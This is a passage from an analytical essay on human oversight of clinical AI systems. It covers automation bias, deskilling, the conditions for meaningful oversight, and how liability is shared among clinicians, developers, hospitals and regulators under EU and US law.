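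Pozzi and colleagues also object to a general policy of overruling the AI, since official guidelines that require doctors to be able to do so rarely explain when they should. They suggest that the doctor might reconsider, gather more evidence or settle on a shorter course of blood thinners. This is more realistic than either obeying or ignoring the system, but a compromise is not automatically safer than either original plan, and a short course could still cause bleeding. In an emergency, the doctor also needs some idea of what to do if further thought doesn't help.

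Kempt and Nagel propose a simpler rule, that physicians should consult a colleague whenever the system contradicts their diagnosis. Pozzi and colleagues reply that this takes time, which a patient with a clot may not have, and that the second physician may propose yet another treatment. They add that the rule makes agreement look safer than it is. If the doctor and the software both miss a stroke, nobody consults a colleague, and the doctor may feel more certain.

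### Overreliance and loss of skill

Human oversight improves care only if doctors catch bad advice without rejecting too much good advice. Suppose a real system gave unsafe advice 2% of the time, and doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, as they did in Festor and colleagues' simulated ward. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones. That trade-off may well be worthwhile, since a doctor who rejects one safe dose will often choose another safe one.

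Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without properly examining it. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, an article on the ethics of AI-assisted care, cites studies suggesting that clinicians do this under time pressure, though it calls the concerns "growing but not yet definitive". It adds that clinicians often notice the evidence that fits the AI's answer and ignore the rest.

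The order of events may make this worse. A doctor usually asks for a colleague's opinion when she is in doubt, but *When the Algorithm Speaks First* points out that software produces an assessment of every case before she asks. Kempt and Nagel foresaw that a doctor might read the system's diagnosis and then reason backwards from it to her own. One of their remedies is software that responds only after the doctor has made a diagnosis. This seems a good precaution, though a doctor in a hurry could enter a careless guess just to see the system's answer.

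Overreliance may also erode the skills that doctors need to recognise an AI system's errors. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* describes this as a documented risk that is greatest for young clinicians, who may never learn to reason through a case unaided ("never-skilling"). One clinician in the stroke study said that colleagues already ordered many unnecessary MRI scans when they were sure of the diagnosis, because they didn't trust themselves, and feared that with AI they might one day be unable to manage without help. If doctors' judgement got worse in this way, it would become more reasonable for each of them to defer to the software, and fewer would be able to notice when it failed.

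Results from language models are harder to reconcile with giving the doctor the last word. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks, and in such cases the human contribution makes the result worse. It no longer looks safe to claim in general, as Amann and colleagues did in 2020, that patients can expect the best outcome only from staff who can decide when to use a system and how to interpret it.

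But the article also says that these tasks, like licensing exams, don't reflect the full breadth of clinical practice. Someone still has to examine the patient and decide which findings to give the system. *From model failure to system harm* notes that how well people do with language models varies by task and between studies. Hospitals therefore have reason to measure, for each use, whether the doctor's involvement helps and how doctors respond when the advice is wrong.

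### Conditions for real oversight

Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, describe human oversight of medical AI as more "symbolic reassurance" than real protection, partly because working constraints keep clinicians from questioning the output properly. In a 2026 commentary summarised by Duke Health's *Comment*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen list four conditions for real oversight: the clinician needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene.

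The doctor in the invented case did not know that the software performed poorly on younger patients, and on a busy night she may have had only minutes to think about the score. She presumably had the authority to order another scan, but this would have helped only if the hospital had a scanner free and someone to operate it. Explainability can give doctors knowledge, but it does little to give them time, authority or the means to act. The argument that Amann and colleagues made in 2020 therefore depends on the hospital providing these as well.

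Clinicians can have formal authority to disagree but little power to do so in practice. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* found that staff who could notice, record or report a concern did not necessarily have any control over the final decision. If a junior doctor must justify in writing every score she rejects but none that she accepts, she will probably reject fewer.

*The Misguided Expectations of Human Overseers in AI in Healthcare* (2025), a commentary based on workshops and fieldwork in hospitals, warns that requiring doctors to train continuously in digital skills strains them and creates a false sense of security, because the training doesn't make them software experts. A short list of the kinds of patients for whom a system often fails would probably help them more than a course on neural networks.

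Doctors also cannot detect some errors while treating individual patients, however much time they have. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer and less severe, and would divide the work among several people. In their example of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist or emergency doctor reviews each patient's result, a senior radiologist audits the decisions, and safety officers watch for changes in the software's performance. An auditor could notice that the software keeps missing strokes in people under 50, whereas a doctor who sees two such patients a month would probably put the misses down to chance. A hospital that has nobody doing this work has little ground for blaming a doctor who doesn't notice the pattern.

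## Dividing responsibility and liability among clinicians, developers, hospitals and regulators

In their 2018 article, Vayena and colleagues give a task to nearly everyone involved in medical AI. Developers should explain to doctors the general logic behind the software's decisions and openly document how the software changes. Regulators and scientific societies should work out how to recognise and limit bias in training data, and ethics committees should check that developers comply. Regulators also have to keep monitoring products after approval, because software that learns can change with each use, too often to test every version in a trial. Hospitals should use the software in a way that leaves room for patients and staff to talk. Outside audits may be needed, and sound ethical practice could become a condition of accreditation.

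This list gives doctors little to do beyond understanding the basics of the tools they use. It gives insurers no task, although Vayena and colleagues worry that an insurer might refuse to pay for a treatment that the software recommends against. That insurer would in effect be making part of the clinical decision, and the article doesn't discuss whether the insurer should be held responsible for the result.

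On liability, they write only that its "allocation and grounds" need clarifying, without proposing how to divide it. They argue that hospitals, physicians and developers will hesitate to adopt the technology if they can't predict what they might have to pay. This is a good reason to have a clear rule, but it doesn't favour any particular one, since even a law that made doctors pay for everything would be predictable.

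### One device and four causes of harm

Vayena and colleagues imagined a device that predicts mutations from images of tumour tissue, and it is a useful test of these duties. Suppose a pathologist uploads a slide from a lung tumour, and the device reports a mutation that a drug targets. The mutation was never there, so the tumour spreads during the four months the patient takes the drug. Vayena and colleagues don't say who would be responsible, so the answers below are inferences from the tasks they assign.

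Suppose the company trained the device mostly on slides from older white men, and the patient is a young black woman. The 2018 article gives a nearly identical example of biased data. The pathologist could hardly have known about the bias. Under the article's principles, responsibility falls first on the company, which chose the slides, and then on whoever was supposed to check them.

If the company tested the device only on adults and clearly stated this, but a hospital used it on a 14-year-old, most of the responsibility seems to move to the hospital. The article supports this only weakly, since its passage on hospitals is about personal contact with patients, not matching tools to patients. The company may keep some responsibility, because it receives every image on its own cloud platform and could have asked for the patient's age and refused the image.

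An update might also have made the device worse at reading slides from laboratories that use a particular stain. Vayena and colleagues want developers to document such changes under procedures that regulators set. A company that skipped the procedure would be responsible, but if the regulator never created one, it would be partly responsible itself. Vayena and colleagues do not include regulators among those who might be liable, however, so the regulator might not have to pay anything.

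Finally, the pathologist might have ignored an on-screen warning that the slide contained too little tumour tissue. The article sets no duty that covers this directly, but the pathologist is the obvious person to answer for it. This would be less obvious if the warning appeared on half of all slides, because people learn to ignore such frequent warnings and the company could have foreseen that.

One of the device's selling points is that hospitals can use it where genetic testing is unavailable. Doctors there would have no independent way to check its prediction, so the people who build, approve and buy the device have to do more of the checking beforehand.

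### Systemic oversight

Blasimme and Vayena's broader answer to the problem of many parties is systemic oversight, which they developed for research on large health datasets. In *Systemic Oversight*, they introduce it with an imagined study of diet and ageing that follows thousands of people for years, where nobody can foresee at the start everything that might happen to the participants' data.

The approach combines two older ideas, adaptive governance and principles-based regulation. Adaptive governance means revising rules on a schedule as evidence comes in, with several bodies whose tasks partly overlap. Under principles-based regulation, which British financial regulators promoted, a regulator states broad aims and leaves firms to work out how to meet them. The six principles in the table come from *Towards Adaptive Governance in Big Data Health Research*. The last column is an inference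 about how they apply to the tumour device.

| Principle | In health data research | For the tumour device |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptivity | Oversight can cope with new forms of data | Rules that still work when the device starts reading scans too |
| Flexibility | Treat data according to use, and not only source | Stricter checks when a prediction decides the treatment |
| Monitoring | Keep looking for harms that nobody could foresee | Compare predictions with later genetic tests |
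| Responsiveness | Limit the damage when something goes wrong | Warn doctors and retest affected patients |
| Reflexivity | Question how research classifies groups of people | Ask whether the device fails some ethnic groups more often |
| Inclusiveness | Give all relevant parties a say | Put patients on the hospital's AI committee |

Blasimme and Vayena apply the approach to patient care in their Oxford handbook chapter on AI ethics, a draft of which dates from April 2019. They consider clinical validation (proof that a system works on real patients) a crucial issue. They suggest that hospitals set up "clinical AI oversight bodies" to advise their administrators.

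Some hospitals now have such bodies. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes a committee at UW Health in Wisconsin that tests predictive models on the hospital's own data and looks at alarm rates, fairness and effects on patients. But the committee doesn't necessarily review AI inside an approved medical device if the hospital can't modify the model and its performance is already well known. It might therefore never review the tumour device, even if the hospital used it on the wrong patients.

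The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, has moved in the same direction with recommendations written with the Coalition for Health AI. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) summarises them: a governance committee, testing on local patients before use, and continuous monitoring afterwards. Duke-Margolis (2026) adds that the guidance treats near misses and declining performance as patient safety events. The guidance comes close to what Vayena and colleagues wanted from accreditation in 2018, but it leaves many details to each hospital.

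Systemic oversight could prevent some of the harms in the tumour example, but it can't settle who pays for them. Vayena and Blasimme write that their principles have a formal function more than a substantive one, and that they work within "pre-existing legal rules". The principles therefore can't settle how a hospital and a developer should split damages if those rules don't cover it. Responsiveness comes closest, since it requires someone to limit the damage, but it doesn't specify who should pay for that.

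Overlapping tasks may even make the question harder. Three bodies watching for errors are more likely to catch one than a single body, but if they all miss it, each can say it was relying on the other two. The approach also depends on regulated organisations acting in good faith, and a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason not to disclose its near misses.

### Should developers share the responsibility?

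Smith and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, give the most direct argument for holding developers responsible too. They hold that people are morally responsible for a result if they acted freely and could reasonably have foreseen it. A software company meets both conditions, because nobody forces it to sell clinical software and it knows the software will sometimes be wrong. The doctor may be less free, because she can't easily refuse a system that a national health body recommends, the hospital has bought, her insurer expects her to use and the patient asks for.

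Smith and colleagues don't think a company can transfer all responsibility to a doctor by warning her to double-check the output. They accept that a doctor who follows a glaringly dangerous recommendation is responsible for doing so. But the company sells the software because it detects things she can't, and then expects her to notice when it is wrong. The company can also foresee that she will sometimes fail.

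Smith and colleagues' argument establishes that developers have some responsibility, but foreseeability does little to determine how much. Every maker of a medical product, even one that has tested it thoroughly, can foresee that it will occasionally fail. A careful company differs from a careless one in how it handles that risk, and Smith and colleagues do ask companies to identify risks and either reduce them or explain why they are too small to matter.

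They would decide the shares after each incident, preferably using criteria the parties had agreed on before anyone used the system, but they don't supply the criteria. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, an interview study with likely users of a heart diagnosis system, observes that few authors have explained how to allocate responsibility between clinicians and technologists. Most of its respondents wanted health professionals to be fully responsible, and those who suggested sharing responsibility were mostly patients. Smith and colleagues' more practical proposal is a pooled insurance fund, which could compensate patients before anyone calculated exact shares of blame. However, a fund that charged every company the same would do little to reward careful ones.

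Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, also want to include developers, along with the engineers who assess a system's safety. But they conclude that nobody fully meets the usual conditions of control and knowledge for the system's decisions. Their example is a system that recommends fluids for patients with sepsis. It can't record fluid that a patient loses through the skin and lungs, so it may recommend more when anyone at the bedside can see that the patient is waterlogged. The designers can't specify everything a good doctor would consider, and the doctor can't see how the system weighed the factors it used.

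If that is right, holding more people responsible doesn't close the responsibility gap. Habli and colleagues therefore want to revise the idea of moral responsibility, and they leave the law aside. A less drastic answer is to hold people responsible for the parts they do control. Developers can't predict every recommendation, but they can write a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Habli and colleagues want them to keep revising it after hospitals start using the system. A developer who stopped revising it would be responsible for that, whether or not they controlled any single prediction.

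Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) suggest another solution, in which people take responsibility for things they are not strictly to blame for. They think this would make it permissible to use black box AI in healthcare. A head of department already does something similar when she apologises for a mistake by a doctor she has never met. This approach works better for explanations and apologies than for compensation, because few companies volunteer to pay damages they don't owe.

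In *It is not about AI, it is about humans*, Giubilini argues that we can learn from talk of responsibility gaps what obligations health professionals already had before AI. One can go further than he does and doubt that the gaps are unique to AI, which may just make them more common. When a patient dies from a drug reaction that no trial had detected, nobody is to blame, though the doctor still has to tell the family what happened.

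*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that a clinician's accountability can't pass to a tool, which resembles Verdicchio and Perin's case against blaming software. This argument doesn't count against sharing responsibility with a company, because its managers are capable of ethical judgement.

Responsibility is harder to share with people who work further from the bedside. In *Suspended responsibility*, Willem, Buyx and Müller (2025) studied how machine learning researchers think about their responsibility as their work moves from the laboratory into practice. As the title suggests, they see problems with adding researchers to models of shared responsibility. A scientist who publishes a method for reading tissue images may not know which company will use it five years later, or on whom. If the scientist leaves responsibility to the company, and the company says it relied on published science,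 adding the scientist to the model still leaves the patient with nobody to ask. A workable scheme would have to specify who takes over which task when the software changes hands.

### Following or overruling the software

Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, imagine a clinician who disagrees with an AI system's advice to operate on a cancer patient. She follows the advice anyway because the system has always been right before, and the surgery harms the patient. She might also have been sued if she had overruled the system and the tumour had grown.

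In 2020, Amann and colleagues asked what happens legally when a physician follows or overrules an AI system, but they left the question to the courts and expected an answer fairly soon. They also reported an argument by Philipp Hacker and colleagues that doctors may one day have to use certain tools to avoid a malpractice suit, and that explainability would then probably be a legal precondition.

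Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, work out what a doctor would do with an opaque system if she cared only about avoiding damages. She pays nothing if she follows correct advice and the full damages if she overrules it. If she follows wrong advice, she may pay only a share, because she can argue that the system misled her. If *p* is the chance that the system is right, *L* is the damages, and *s* is her share after following wrong advice, then following the advice costs her (1 − *p*)*sL* on average and overruling it costs *pL*. Following is therefore cheaper whenever *p* is greater than *s*/(1 + *s*).

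Suppose the damages for a wrong decision are €300,000, and a clinician pays half if she followed the AI system but all of it if she overruled the system. If the system is right only 40% of the time, following it costs her €90,000 on average and overruling it costs €120,000. She would practise defensive medicine by following a system that is usually wrong to reduce her own liability.

The model probably exaggerates the danger. A doctor who has examined the patient may have good reason to think the system is wrong in this case, whatever its average accuracy. Malpractice law usually requires negligence, as Wei and colleagues explain, so a doctor who overruled the system for a sound medical reason might owe nothing even if she was wrong. If courts found such doctors negligent only a quarter of the time, overruling would cost €30,000 on average and become the cheaper choice.

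Wei and colleagues then consider a system whose explanations are as good as a colleague's. The doctor is then fully liable whether she follows wrong advice or rejects correct advice, because the explanation should have enabled her to tell them apart. This makes it worthwhile for her to check. For a system that is right 70% of the time, their formula implies that checking is worthwhile for any doctor at least half as diligent as a perfect one. If the system is only half as explainable, that threshold rises to about 81%. But the formula assumes that better explanations help doctors catch errors, which the sepsis experiments give some reason to doubt.

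Wei and colleagues write that explainability helps transfer control, and then responsibility, to the practitioner. The manufacturer would remain liable mainly when the explanation misrepresented what the system had done. Companies would therefore have a financial reason to add explanations even if they didn't help anyone. Amann and colleagues hoped explanations would free doctors from defensive medicine, but on this analysis doctors would get that freedom by taking on nearly all the liability.

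### European law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act of 2024 aims to prevent harm but doesn't decide who pays when harm occurs. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, including many medical devices, so that people can oversee them. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The 2024 text applies these duties to AI in medical devices only from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

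Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, warn that the duty of oversight could still affect who pays. They imagine a clinic that buys an accurate system, has its doctors only review the output, and gives them more patients because reviewing is quick. The doctors soon approve everything. When a patient is harmed, the clinic can blame the doctor who oversaw the system, making that doctor a "liability sponge" for mistakes that the developer made or the clinic's workflow encouraged. Article 26 may eventually help the doctor, since a clinic can hardly claim to have supported oversight if it left no time for it.

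The revised Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, matters more for compensation. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if no one proves they were negligent, and it expressly covers software. It applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so the older rules still govern devices already in use. Those rules helped few patients. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases in 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016. They add that patients often sue the doctor or hospital instead, because proving a defect in complex technology is expensive.

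The new directive addresses part of this problem by letting a court order a company to disclose evidence. A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. A manufacturer remains liable for defects from updates under its control, which would help the patient whose tumour device got worse after an update. But Article 7 still defines a defect as a lack of the safety people are entitled to expect. Wei and colleagues point out that a company could argue that a missed lesion is poor performance rather than a lack of safety. If courts accepted that, many patients harmed by a wrong diagnosis would have to sue the doctor or hospital instead.

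A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. Claims against doctors and hospitals therefore depend on national law, which varies a good deal. France and Italy, for example, allow compensation for the loss of a chance of recovery. This would matter to the lung cancer patient, who may be unable to prove that the right drug would have saved her but could perhaps show that four months on the wrong one had reduced her chances.

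### Law in the United States

American patients who sue a doctor generally have to prove negligence, and Wei and colleagues note that many states cap the damages. Product liability claims are much more common in the United States than in Europe, but in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval through the strictest route blocks many state-law claims that a device was unsafe. Most AI devices reach the market by easier routes that give manufacturers less protection.

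A 2016 statute exempts some decision support software from device regulation, provided that doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't rely primarily on them. This gives developers a legal incentive to explain their software, much as Amann and colleagues wanted. The exemption doesn't extend to software that analyses medical images, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would still regulate the tumour device.

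The FDA has also found a way to handle updates, which Vayena and colleagues saw as a problem in 2018. *Clinical Domain*, a guide to AI governance in academic medical centres, mentions the agency's guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a developer describes future changes and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan before the developer makes the changes. If the company behind the tumour device released an update outside its plan, a patient's lawyer could use the plan to show what the company had promised to do.
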